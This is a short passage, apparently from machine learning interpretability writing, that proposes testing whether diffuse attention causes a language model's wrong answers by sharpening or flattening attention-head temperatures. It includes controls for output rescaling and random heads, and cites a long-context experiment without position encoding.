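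To test whether diffuse attention causes wrong answers, researchers could lower the temperature of selected heads on questions a model gets wrong, until the heads' entropy matches its usual level on correct answers of the same length. They would also raise the temperature on questions the model gets right. If sharpening attention corrected many wrong answers and flattening it made many right answers wrong, diffuse attention would help cause errors as well as predict them. If neither change had much effect, high entropy would only be a sign of a problem elsewhere.

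Changing the temperature also changes the magnitude of a head's output and the share of weight on an attention sink. One control should therefore rescale the output by the same amount without changing the attention weights, and another should apply the same temperatures to randomly chosen heads. Such a test can give a clear result. In the long-text experiment on a model without position encoding, sharpening attention alone brought perplexity close to normal at twice the training length.
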